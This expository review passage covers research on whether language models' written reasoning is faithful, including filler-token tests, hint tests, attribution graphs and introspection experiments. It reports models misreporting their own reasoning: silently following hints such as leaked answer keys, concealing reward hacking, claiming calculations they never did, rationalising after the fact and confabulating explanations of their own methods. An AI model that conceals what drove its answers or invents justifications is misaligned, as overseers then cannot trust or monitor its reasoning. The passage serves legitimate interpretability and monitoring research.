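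Lanham and colleagues found that commercial models of the time gained nothing from dots. Some newer models do gain from them, without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put dots, counting or the alphabet between the question and the answer. On small systems of equations, this raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The gain was much smaller when DeepSeek V3 had to recall two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and add them. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 21% to 24%.

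Brauer and colleagues could read the intermediate values at the dots with the logit lens. In the two-fact sums, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the total just before the answer. They also copied the stored activity at the dots from one system of equations into another. This changed the answer in 35% of cases, and in 6% the model gave the answer to the system the activity came from. So the answer draws on the activity at the dots, although most of the changed answers were wrong for both systems.

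Tests that replace a model's reasoning with dots are harder to interpret because a recent model that still gives the same answer may have computed it while processing the dots.

### Reasoning about the wrong maze

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested whether reasoning has to be relevant to the problem. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through 30 × 30 mazes. In the training data, each path followed a log of every cell that a standard search algorithm had considered. For some models, the researchers shuffled the logs so that each maze had a different maze's log.

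A model trained on paths alone solved 10.0% of new mazes of the kind used in training. A model trained with the right logs solved 79.9% of them, and one trained with the wrong logs solved 83.3%. Another pair of models was tested on cave-like mazes, a different kind. The one trained with the right logs solved 62.1%, and the one trained with the wrong logs solved 95.4%. The models trained on wrong logs never wrote a valid log.

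It isn't clear why irrelevant logs help. They may serve as extra positions to compute at, much like dots. This fits another result, in which accuracy fell when only some of the logs were wrong and recovered as nearly all of them became wrong. A model can learn to ignore what its logs contain if they are all wrong, but a mix of right and wrong logs gives it no way to determine when to rely on them. Valmeekam and colleagues themselves conclude that consistent logs matter more than correct ones.

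*Shape of Thought* offers a different explanation for why models can learn from incorrect solutions to maths and coding problems. Such solutions often contain many valid steps, and their style is closer to the model's own. This explanation is plausible for a proof with one mistake, but it doesn't explain why a log of the wrong maze should help.

The maze models had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens. They were not trained on any human language, so the words in the logs had no meaning for them beyond the training task. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely similar results after further training Qwen3 8B, an ordinary language model, which makes the finding harder to dismiss. These experiments show that researchers can train a model to write irrelevant reasoning and still answer well, but not that models usually do this without such training.

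Training that rewards only the answer might push models in that direction. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on cave-like mazes from 56% to 89% in the models trained on similar mazes with the right logs, but the share of correct answers with a valid log fell from 81% to 43%. In the models trained on the other kind of maze, that share stayed at about 98%.

### Evidence that ordinary models use the meaning

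The human text used to train a model contains many passages in which a number worked out in one sentence reappears in the next. The easiest way for the model to store a result is therefore probably to write it in words that carry their ordinary meaning, and several kinds of evidence suggest that models usually do this.

Lanham and colleagues' tests are evidence against the idea that the wording of a model's reasoning carries a private code, since adding mistakes to the reasoning affected the model's answers but rewording it hardly did. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) reports the same contrast in two models that answer questions about sound. Both tests are necessary, because a model that ignored its reasoning would also be unaffected by rewording.

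Rewording is an imprecise test, however. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), which compares written reasoning across languages, found that its paraphrases changed much of the text despite instructions to keep the meaning. If the answer changes, the paraphrase may have lost some of the content. If the answer stays the same after so much rewriting, that is better evidence, because the answer is unlikely to depend on the exact wording.

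Brauer and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They also had DeepSeek V3 solve 500 of the systems of equations with written steps. Each intermediate value became readable inside the model just before the model wrote it down. With dots instead of written steps, the same values were spread over many positions. At least on these problems, the written numbers match the computation in both content and timing.

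He and colleagues shuffled the finished reasoning of four open models on maths benchmarks. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points, but shuffling the tokens hurt accuracy as much as deleting all the reasoning. The models evidently rely on intact sentences, though perhaps only the one that states the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that errors near the end of the reasoning affected a 3-billion-parameter model almost 20 times less once the researchers removed the line stating the answer. A model can use its steps to compute the answer while writing them and then copy the result, in which case corrupting the finished steps would make them look useless.

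### Computing and justifying

The same response can contain reasoning that computes an answer and reasoning that justifies one already reached. The model computes where the ball is by writing out the positions 5, 5, 4, 4 and so on, while a closing sentence about why the ball must be under cup 1 only justifies that answer.

Making a task longer helps show whether it needs written steps. A researcher could ask about 5, 10, 20 and 40 swaps, with and without written steps. If accuracy drops towards guessing without the steps but stays high with them, the model is using the text to compute the answer. The small models in He and colleagues' study fit this pattern. With written steps, they were right every time on lists of up to 128 shuffles. When the researchers replaced those steps with filler, accuracy was between 1.5 and 1.9%, about the same as guessing.

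On the maths benchmark MATH-500, replacing the reasoning with filler lowered the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 60 points. The drop shows that these models need their written steps. A future model might not, because it is unknown how many problems in such a mixed set could be solved without them.

Many questions cannot be extended to require more steps. For example, whether "telling on people" is appropriate depends on a few considerations that a model can combine in one pass, so its written reasoning is more likely to justify an answer it has already computed. The probe results fit this division between questions that need written steps and questions that don't, since early answers are easier to decode for social judgements and MMLU-Redux than for logical deduction and GPQA-Diamond.

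The type of task is only a rough guide to whether a particular model relies on its written steps. A model may write out and rely on steps for a sum it could have done without them. It may also recall the answer to a well-known puzzle and then write steps that played no part in reaching it. Changing the numbers in the puzzle is a simple way to detect this.

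## Does the written reasoning name what moved the answer?

Written reasoning can produce an answer and still leave out what influenced it, as the train sum left out the brother's remark that had turned 35 minutes into 45. To study such omissions, researchers use the *hint test*. They ask a model a question, ask it again with a hint that points to one answer, and keep the cases where the model switches to that answer. Only the hint differs between the two prompts, so it probably caused most of the switches. The researchers then count how often the reasoning mentions the hint.

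The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They planted cues such as an expert's opinion or a pattern in the positions of the right answers. The cues systematically shifted the models' answers but didn't appear in the written reasoning, which changed to support the answer the cue favoured on other grounds.

### The test on reasoning models

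Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers increased the rate of acknowledgement only modestly before it levelled off. Young summarises these results and extends the experiment in *Lie to Me* (2026).

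Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond. For each question, he chose one wrong option at random and made all six hints point to it. The table covers the five hints that added text to the prompt. The last two columns give the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint, as judged by two methods.

| Hint | What the prompt claims | Answers switched | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Acknowledged, keywords and three judges |
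|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags in the prompt give this as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access | Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

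The two methods' results differ most, by 43 points, for the hint attributed to a professor. One method used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other first searched for phrases such as "professor said", counted any match as an acknowledgement, and sent only the remaining cases to three other language models. The gap most likely arose because models often mentioned the professor and then argued for the answer as if they had found it themselves, so a reader would learn that there was a hint but not that it decided the answer.

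The choice of judge also changes which models look most open about what moved their answers. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 by the keyword method, at 98.9%, but seventh by Sonnet's judgements, at 68.3%. Sonnet's figures range from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with 69.7% overall. The number of parameters a model uses for each token predicts almost none of this variation.

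DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues had reported. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the available version of the model may have changed, and that his judge accepted more as an acknowledgement. With so many possible causes, we can't conclude much about R1 in general from either figure. The figures are more useful for comparing models or hints within one experiment.

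Even those comparisons need care, because models sometimes change their answers for no particular reason. Young's sixth hint only reordered the options so that the chosen one came first, and about 3% of answers switched to it. If a similar share would have switched under any hint, that accounts for roughly 190 of the 650 switches under the consistency hint. In those cases there was no influence to acknowledge, so leaving them out would raise the acknowledgement rate from 35.5% to about 50%. This correction is rough, since reordering the options may itself influence a model, but it shows that when a hint has a weak effect, the measured rate can understate how often models acknowledge hints that did change their answers.

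How often a model appears to acknowledge the hint also depends on which text a researcher reads. By a keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces and 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young thinks the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but a final answer is usually a short summary that leaves out most of the reasoning. Whichever explanation is right, someone who reads only the final answer will usually miss the hint.

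### When following a hint earns a reward

*Reward hacking* means earning a reward in training in a way the designers didn't intend, such as following a hint instead of solving the problem. According to Young, Chen and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning made models use hints more, the models mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases. Such training rewards the outcome, so mentioning the hint earns no extra reward. Habit may also contribute. A model that meets an odd hint for the first time has to work out whether it is reliable, and can write out that reasoning. After thousands of rewarded examples, it may follow the hint without deliberation.

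Whether a hint is right also seems to affect whether a model acknowledges it. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers gave R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful ones but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. The model may comment on a harmful hint because it conflicts with what the model works out, whereas a helpful hint agrees with it. Every hint in tests like Young's points to a wrong answer, so the acknowledgement rates may be higher than they would be for correct hints.

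### Working back from a suggested answer

Attribution graphs show in one case how a suggested answer can get into the reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues compared three calculations by Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the first, Haiku needed the square root of 0.64. The graph showed that it took the square root of 64, so the step it wrote was the one it had carried out.

In the second case, Haiku needed the cosine of 23423, which it can't calculate directly. It claimed to use a calculator it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for the truth. They can't rule out some calculation that the graph missed. For example, Haiku may have favoured likely digits, since the cosine of a random angle is most often close to 1 or −1.

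The third calculation used the same cosine, but the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5. In the graph, features for the suggested 4 combined with features for the 5 in the next step and activated a group that represents 4 / 5 = 0.8. Haiku then wrote 0.8 as the cosine, and 5 × 0.8 gives the user's 4.

The answer 0.8 alone wouldn't prove much, because the true cosine is about 0.755 with the angle in radians, and that also rounds to 0.8. The interventions are better evidence. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, Haiku's response moved away from 0.8. When they suppressed the features for "4 / 5 = 0.8" or for saying "8", the response became less likely to begin with an 8.

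The researchers also varied the answer that the user suggested. In the cosine problem, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at whatever number the user gave. In the square-root problem, Haiku always found 8 as the root of 64 and reached the right answer, although its reasoning sometimes expressed doubt. So the suggestion determined the written step only where Haiku couldn't do the calculation.

This resembles the backward planning in the rhyming couplet, except that here the last number shaped the number before it. The final answer may still have depended on the written 0.8, since Haiku had to multiply something by 5. But Haiku misreported where the 0.8 came from, presenting the result of a division as a cosine.

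The example is artificial, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. The graph also doesn't show why Haiku used the suggestion, because attribution graphs don't trace what causes the model's attention patterns.

### Influence spread over many sentences

Most questions don't let a model work backwards from the hint so neatly. Macar and colleagues took reasoning that had followed a hint without mentioning it and placed its opening sentences after the same question without the hint. They let the model finish from there many times, then repeated this with more of the original reasoning. Across 40 MMLU problems, the share of completions that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually as they added sentences, without a jump at any one sentence.

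In *nudged reasoning*, a hint in the prompt biases some of the many small choices a model makes as it writes, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint, so the model probably questioned its reasoning less often.

The hint stays in the prompt, so the model can draw on it at every token. An answer can therefore depend on a hint that the written reasoning doesn't mention, even if the model didn't settle on that answer early.

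*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) uses this procedure to measure how much of the reasoning it takes to carry most of a cue's influence on the answer. It takes 40 pieces of reasoning in which a 14-billion-parameter version of R1 followed a misleading cue in a medical question without mentioning it. It cuts each piece after every fourth sentence, places the text before the cut after the question without the cue, and samples 30 answers. The point where the cue's answer first reaches a probability of one half is called x₅₀. An early x₅₀ would suggest that a few opening sentences are enough, and a late one that the influence builds up over the course of the reasoning.

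Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separated the effect that passes through the reasoning from the effect that bypasses it. Let x be the question and c the reasoning the model writes for it. Let x_h be the question with the hint, c_h the reasoning written for that version, and p_h the probability of the hinted answer. Then

direct effect = E[p_h(x_h, c) − p_h(x, c)]

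indirect effect = E[p_h(x, c_h) − p_h(x, c)]

where E is the average over questions. The direct effect comes from adding the hint and keeping the original reasoning. The indirect effect comes from leaving the hint out but using the reasoning that the model wrote under its influence.

Suppose that without the brother's remark, the model gives "no" a probability of 4% after writing its own sum. If adding the remark but keeping that sum raises the probability to 10%, the direct effect is 6 points. If leaving out the remark but substituting the sum with 45 minutes raises it from 4% to 85%, the indirect effect is 81 points. The remark would then affect the answer mainly through the sum, even though the sum doesn't mention it.

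Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor hint influenced answers indirectly, through the written reasoning, in all three small models they tested and on all three sets of questions. This indirect effect was larger than the hint's direct effect for Llama 3 8B on two of the sets, but smaller for Gemma 3 4B on two. Metadata that gives the answer mostly acted directly, whereas black squares marking the answers mostly acted through the reasoning. With the metadata hint, the reasoning of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, made the hinted answer less likely.

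An indirect effect shows that the reasoning can move the answer, but in the original run the answer may have been settled anyway, so the effect isn't quite the evidence against purely post-hoc reasoning that Zaman and Srivastava take it to be. A model that settles on an answer first may then write a convincing argument for it, and that argument may well persuade the same model when it reads the text without the hint. In the anachronism tests, models often followed even an argument against their own answer. The same limitation applies to reasoning moved from one prompt to another in the nudging experiments.

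A hint's direct effect, measured by adding the hint while keeping the original reasoning in place, helps to distinguish rationalisation from reasoning that changes the answer. If the direct effect is almost zero, the hint probably changes the answer only through the new reasoning. The black squares come closest to this pattern. The metadata hint fits rationalisation better, which is also how Zaman and Srivastava interpret it.

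### Two opposite questions, one answer

Planted hints may be a poor guide to what influences models in ordinary use. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues therefore looked for unmentioned influences in prompts without hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They generated 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", mostly about little-known things with fairly close values. In each pair, the right answer is yes to one question and no to the other. Each model reasoned about and answered each question ten times.

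One pair concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrote that "south of" is not meaningful for places on different continents, and again answered no. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time.

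Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to the whole group of similar questions, such as all those asking which book is shorter, had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points. The model also had to do worse on the question whose right answer went against this leaning. The table gives the results for 12 of the 16 model versions.

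| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| QwQ-32B | 4.50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base model | 3.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended reasoning | 1.84% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning | 0.04% |

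Reasoning models generally did better, though QwQ-32B was an exception. The base version of Llama did worse than the instruction-tuned one, so a habit of pleasing users, which models can acquire in later training, can't fully explain the results. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

These percentages depend heavily on the questions. An earlier version of *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* used different questions and reported 16.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 5.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7.0% for ChatGPT-4o. The percentages also depend on how often a model declines to answer. With up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no clear yes or no in at least one of ten attempts on 27.1% of the questions. With up to 64,000 tokens, this fell to 6.5%, and the share of unfaithful pairs rose from 0.04% to 0.25%. Arcuschin and colleagues read some of the longer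 responses and found that the model was making up reasons for an answer where it had previously declined to give one.

Models most often kept their answer the same by changing the facts. For example, they gave a film one release date when asked a question and a different date when asked the reverse. Arcuschin and colleagues call this post-hoc rationalisation, but they acknowledge that the wording of a question may affect which facts a model recalls, and that those facts may then determine the answer. In that case the reasoning would be inconsistent but not post-hoc.

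The paper gives two arguments against faulty recall as the explanation. First, in some pairs, the model kept its facts constant for one question and varied them for the other. Second, probes could partly detect the bias before the reasoning began. The second argument is weak, because similarly worded questions share a bias, so the probes may only have recognised the wording. The example of the river and the salt flat is more convincing, because Gemini recalled the same locations both times and changed only its standard for comparing them, which faulty recall can't explain.

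Arcuschin and colleagues also found cases in maths where the model claimed to have shown more than it had. In one competition problem, the task was to find every positive whole number n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, found a solution for n = 1. For n = 2 it tried one combination, which failed, and then reported that "careful examination" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The answer, n = 1, is correct, but the written steps don't prove it. The model may have remembered it or guessed. When shown this step in a separate conversation, the same model judged it invalid.

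### What a missing mention proves

The blogger nostalgebraist, who introduced the logit lens, argued in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024) that researchers had concluded too much from such results. He wrote that faithfulness tests mostly check whether the answer depends on anything besides the written reasoning. He considered such dependence normal, since people also leave out many influences on their decisions, partly because they don't know them all and partly because a full list would be too long.

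His sharpest criticism is of tests that corrupt the reasoning. He imagines a person under outside control who hears herself say that everyone in France speaks Italian, then regains control just before she has to name the main language of Paris. If she says "French", she is telling the truth, but under the test her answer counts as unfaithful. The objection is fair for tests that insert false statements into a model's reasoning, but it doesn't apply to the hint test, in which the model writes all its own reasoning.

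The comparison with human explanations is less persuasive here too. The researchers keep only the cases where the answer switched to the one the hint suggested, so the hint isn't just one of many small influences. Nostalgebraist had assumed that the reasoning in Turpin and colleagues' experiment stayed roughly constant while the answer changed. He later withdrew his account of the experiment but maintained that this didn't affect his broader conclusions.

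He also expected unfaithful reasoning where training discourages a model from revealing how it reaches its answers. The reward-hacking result suggests that unfaithful reasoning can arise without such discouragement, since rewarding only the outcome led to heavy use of hints with almost no mention of them.

Zaman and Srivastava raise a different objection, that the hint test doesn't distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. At least 80% of the switched answers in their small models came with reasoning that didn't mention the hint. They applied two other tests to these cases. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and up to 60% in one. The other test trains the model to forget one reasoning step, then checks whether the answer it gives without written reasoning changes. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half the reasoning this test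 could assess contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

These results don't contradict the hint test, because the tests measure different properties. The dots test checks whether the written reasoning is necessary, in Jia and colleagues' terms, and necessary reasoning can still omit something important. The forgetting test checks whether the model's stored knowledge supports a step, and it covers only answers that the model also gives without the reasoning.

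To find out whether the models could have mentioned the hint, Zaman and Srivastava had each one answer every question 128 times. From the n attempts that followed the hint, of which c mentioned it, they calculated the chance that at least one of k attempts would mention it:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B reached about 0.9 at k = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. For metadata and black squares, the small models' results hardly rose with k. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many omissions under the professor hint reflect incomplete explanations, and that random mentions wouldn't produce the steady rise.

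But if a model has any chance of mentioning the hint in a single attempt, the chance of at least one mention rises steadily with the number of attempts. If a model mentions the hint in 13% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. The result for Gemma is therefore compatible with a model that omits the hint in about 87% of its attempts. The experiment also doesn't show that models omit the hint for lack of space, because it increased the number of attempts rather than their length. Only 36% of the mentions that the automatic judge found were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The researchers repeated the dots and forgetting tests using only reasoning that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held.

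The hint test is best understood as a test of whether the reasoning discloses what influenced the answer. If a hint changed the answer and the reasoning doesn't mention it, anyone who relies on the reasoning will be mistaken about why the model gave that answer. This makes the reasoning faulty as an explanation, which is how many researchers treat it. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using written reasoning presented it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. But the test doesn't show when the model settled on its answer, or whether it could have reached that answer without the reasoning. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests treating the text less as an account of the model's reasoning than as a scratchpad the model uses to work.

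### Hints that take work to follow

Most hints in these tests give the answer directly, so a model can follow them without writing anything down. Emmons and colleagues found that Google's Gemini models rarely followed a hint silently if they first had to decode it. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, repeated the experiment with 11 models from six families. One of their coded hints gives the answer as (X + D) mod 4, with letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which corresponds to option C.

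For each model, the experiment used 60 questions that the model usually answered correctly. The score was how often the model gave the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint, minus how often it chose that answer when there was no hint. For plain hints, this difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. For coded hints, the largest difference was 5 points, for Qwen3-32B.

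Gemini 3 Flash followed plain hints most often but was about average in concealing them. GPT-5.5 concealed them most, though it followed them only moderately often. Its concealment figure is uncertain because the judge may have seen only a summary of its reasoning, and the summary may have left out the hint. Arcuschin and colleagues had excluded OpenAI's reasoning models from their study because OpenAI didn't show their reasoning.

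One explanation for the small effect of coded hints is that a model has to write out the decoding, which reveals the hint. Dhoot and Hao tested this by comparing how well models could decode five kinds of hint, at three levels of difficulty, with and without written reasoning. Some models could decode certain kinds without writing. For example, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could find the remainder of a product of two long numbers this way, which most of the others could not. Every model mentioned the hint in at least 70% of the cases where it followed one, whether or not it needed to write out the decoding. This suggests that need is not the only reason models write it out.

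## Asked afterwards why it said something, does a model report the cause or invent one?

In the hint tests, the reasoning came before the answer and could have helped to produce it, but an explanation given afterwards can't have. It can still be true, but only if the model can get information about what produced the answer. The model can reread the conversation, as anyone could, and draw on general knowledge of how people answer such questions. Each pass can also use the activity that earlier passes left at earlier tokens, so the model might have access to its own state from when it answered.

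### Two routes to 95

Lindsey and colleagues mapped how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other route fixes the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates features for sums that end in 5. Haiku seems to have memorised this last-digit rule, as children memorise their addition tables. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two routes together give the answer.

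The researchers then asked Haiku the sum in conversation, told it to answer in one word, and found the same features behind its answer of 95. When they asked how it had got there, Haiku replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens to make 9. Nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying a 1. The explanation is partly right, since 6 plus 9 matters in both methods, but it describes the method schools teach and leaves out the estimate.

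Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to add and to describe addition separately. Training adjusted its weights in whatever way produced correct sums, and that happened to create the two routes. The model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, in which people carry the 1. Neither process requires the description to match the method the model uses.

This is one example, and the graph may have missed a carrying step. The evidence for the last-digit feature is better, because the researchers also tested it in a different setting. When Haiku completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the same feature helped it predict the year 1995. Replacing it with the feature for 9 plus 9 changed the year to 1998. So Haiku uses the memorised entry even when nobody has asked it to add anything.

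Haiku's explanation would fit an answer of 95 from anyone, so it gives no sign that the model used anything except the text. To test whether models can use more, a researcher has to change the model's earlier internal activity while keeping the text the same.

### A word the model didn't choose

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), an Anthropic paper that tested nine released Claude models and some unreleased variants, describes such an experiment. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked which word came to mind. He then wrote a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. Text that someone else writes into a model's turn is called a *prefill*. When he asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident, models typically answered, correctly, that they hadn't meant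 it.

Next he repeated the conversation and added a vector for the planted word to the model's activity at the tokens of the sentence. He had made the vector by recording the activity just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for 100 other words. The text was the same as before, but Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often.

Lindsey measured this over 50 random pairs of sentences and words, with several controls. In one, he added the vector for a different word, to check that the effect didn't come from just any disturbance. In another, he added the right vector too late, at the follow-up question, and found no similar effect. He also tested whether the model could still copy the sentence, in case the vector had overwritten what it had read.

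Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest drops in how often they disowned the word, and many of the other models showed smaller ones. Lindsey gives the sizes only in charts. Each model's result is its largest drop across all the layers and strengths he tried, and with 50 pairs some settings will produce large drops by chance. But he measured each drop from whichever control had the lower rate, which makes the effect look smaller.

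If the model judged the word from the text alone, it should give the same answer in both conversations, because the evidence would be the same. The change in its answer suggests that it uses its earlier activity. The timing also matters, because if representing bread while answering the question were enough, the late vector should have worked too. Lindsey interprets the result as the model comparing the word in its turn with its earlier "intention", meaning its stored prediction of what it was going to say.

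A simpler possibility is that the model misreads the sentence. The activity at the sentence also represents its meaning, so adding the vector may make the sentence seem related to bread, and "bread" seem a natural response to it. The model would then be judging the response afresh, not recalling an intention. The copying test doesn't rule this out, since a model might copy the exact words using early layers while a later layer misrepresents their meaning. Lindsey accepts that the model could be using anything from the raw input to a finished intention.

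On either reading, the model invents its reason. When Opus 4.1 accepted a planted word, it explained how the sentence had brought the word to mind. This was false, because Lindsey had chosen the word at random and planted the concept himself. The vector contained "bread" but no information about where "bread" came from, so the model could not have found the true cause there. In one of the two published examples, the model stood by its explanation, while in the other it noticed how strange the explanation was and backed away from it. A model's answer to "Did you mean to say that?" can therefore depend on its earlier state even when its answer to "Why?" is made up.

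### Swapping the stored question

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, ran a similar test on an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, without an artificial vector. They gave it an open-ended request, such as "think of a food and explain why it is interesting". Over 50 attempts, the instruction-tuned model chose the same few topics much more consistently than the base model did, which suggests that it had largely settled on a topic before writing. The researchers then started its answer with "Haggis is", let it finish, and asked it whether someone else had written the opening.

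In the five topics tested, the model gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that the opening was a prefill. Replacing the stored activity for the user's request with activity from a request to describe haggis lowered that probability to below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth. The reverse swap made the model deny having written answers that it had written freely. This worked in all eight topics tried, though not always at the same point in the text.

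The swap still had its effect when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. So the model seems to make the comparison when asked, rather than rely on a record, kept while writing the answer, of which words were its own.

G. and Lindsey conclude that the model stores its intended topic at the user's words and checks the answer against it. But their swap replaced everything the model had stored about the request, including the request itself. If the stored request now amounts to "Describe haggis", "Haggis is" is an obvious way to begin, even if the model never had a plan. A stricter test would change only the food the model had settled on.

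### Noticing something without knowing what

In another experiment, Lindsey told models that he might inject a "thought" into their internal activity, then asked whether they noticed one and what it was about. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words.

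The vectors didn't make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, such as whether most spiders have six legs, so a general bias towards yes doesn't explain its answers. But the wording of the question mattered a great deal. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

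This test worked best about two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1's layers. The planted-word test worked best slightly over halfway, and adding the vector at the two-thirds point had no effect in that test. Lindsey takes this to mean that models have several separate, narrow abilities rather than one general view of their own workings. A model's ability to detect a planted concept is therefore no reason to expect it to describe accurately how it adds numbers.

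Other researchers have found similar abilities in open models, but also reasons to doubt their significance. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) studied a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which by default denied that anyone had injected anything. Yet the logit lens showed clear signs of detection inside the model, which weakened in the final layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A denial may therefore be a habit from training rather than a failure to detect the injection.

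The same model was much worse at identifying the concept. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. Perfect identification would carry about 3.2 bits if all nine were equally common.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model using 821 concepts. At some layers and strengths, more than 85% of the model's wrong guesses were "apple". The model apparently detected something unusual but couldn't identify it, and named a common noun. In a 405-billion-parameter Llama model, "apple" rarely made up more than 40% of the wrong guesses. An earlier version of the paper interpreted some of its results as direct access to the model's internal state, but the researchers have since lost confidence in that interpretation.

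Lindsey had come across the same word, as "apple" and "elephant" were the most common false alarms from a variant of Opus 4 that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests. A model can therefore correctly report that something has happened but guess what it was, and it may present both with equal confidence.

### Training a model to explain itself

If models describe themselves badly because nothing in training rewards true descriptions, rewarding such descriptions might help. It helps with injected concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Rivera and Africa gave models a small amount of extra training, after which the models detected up to 95.5% of injections, with no false alarms, and named 71.2% of concepts that weren't in the training data.

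Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe more ordinary processes. They used three kinds of question:

- What sort of text activates a given feature?
- How would the output change if activity from another prompt replaced some of the model's own?
- Would the answer change without certain words in the prompt, such as a hint?

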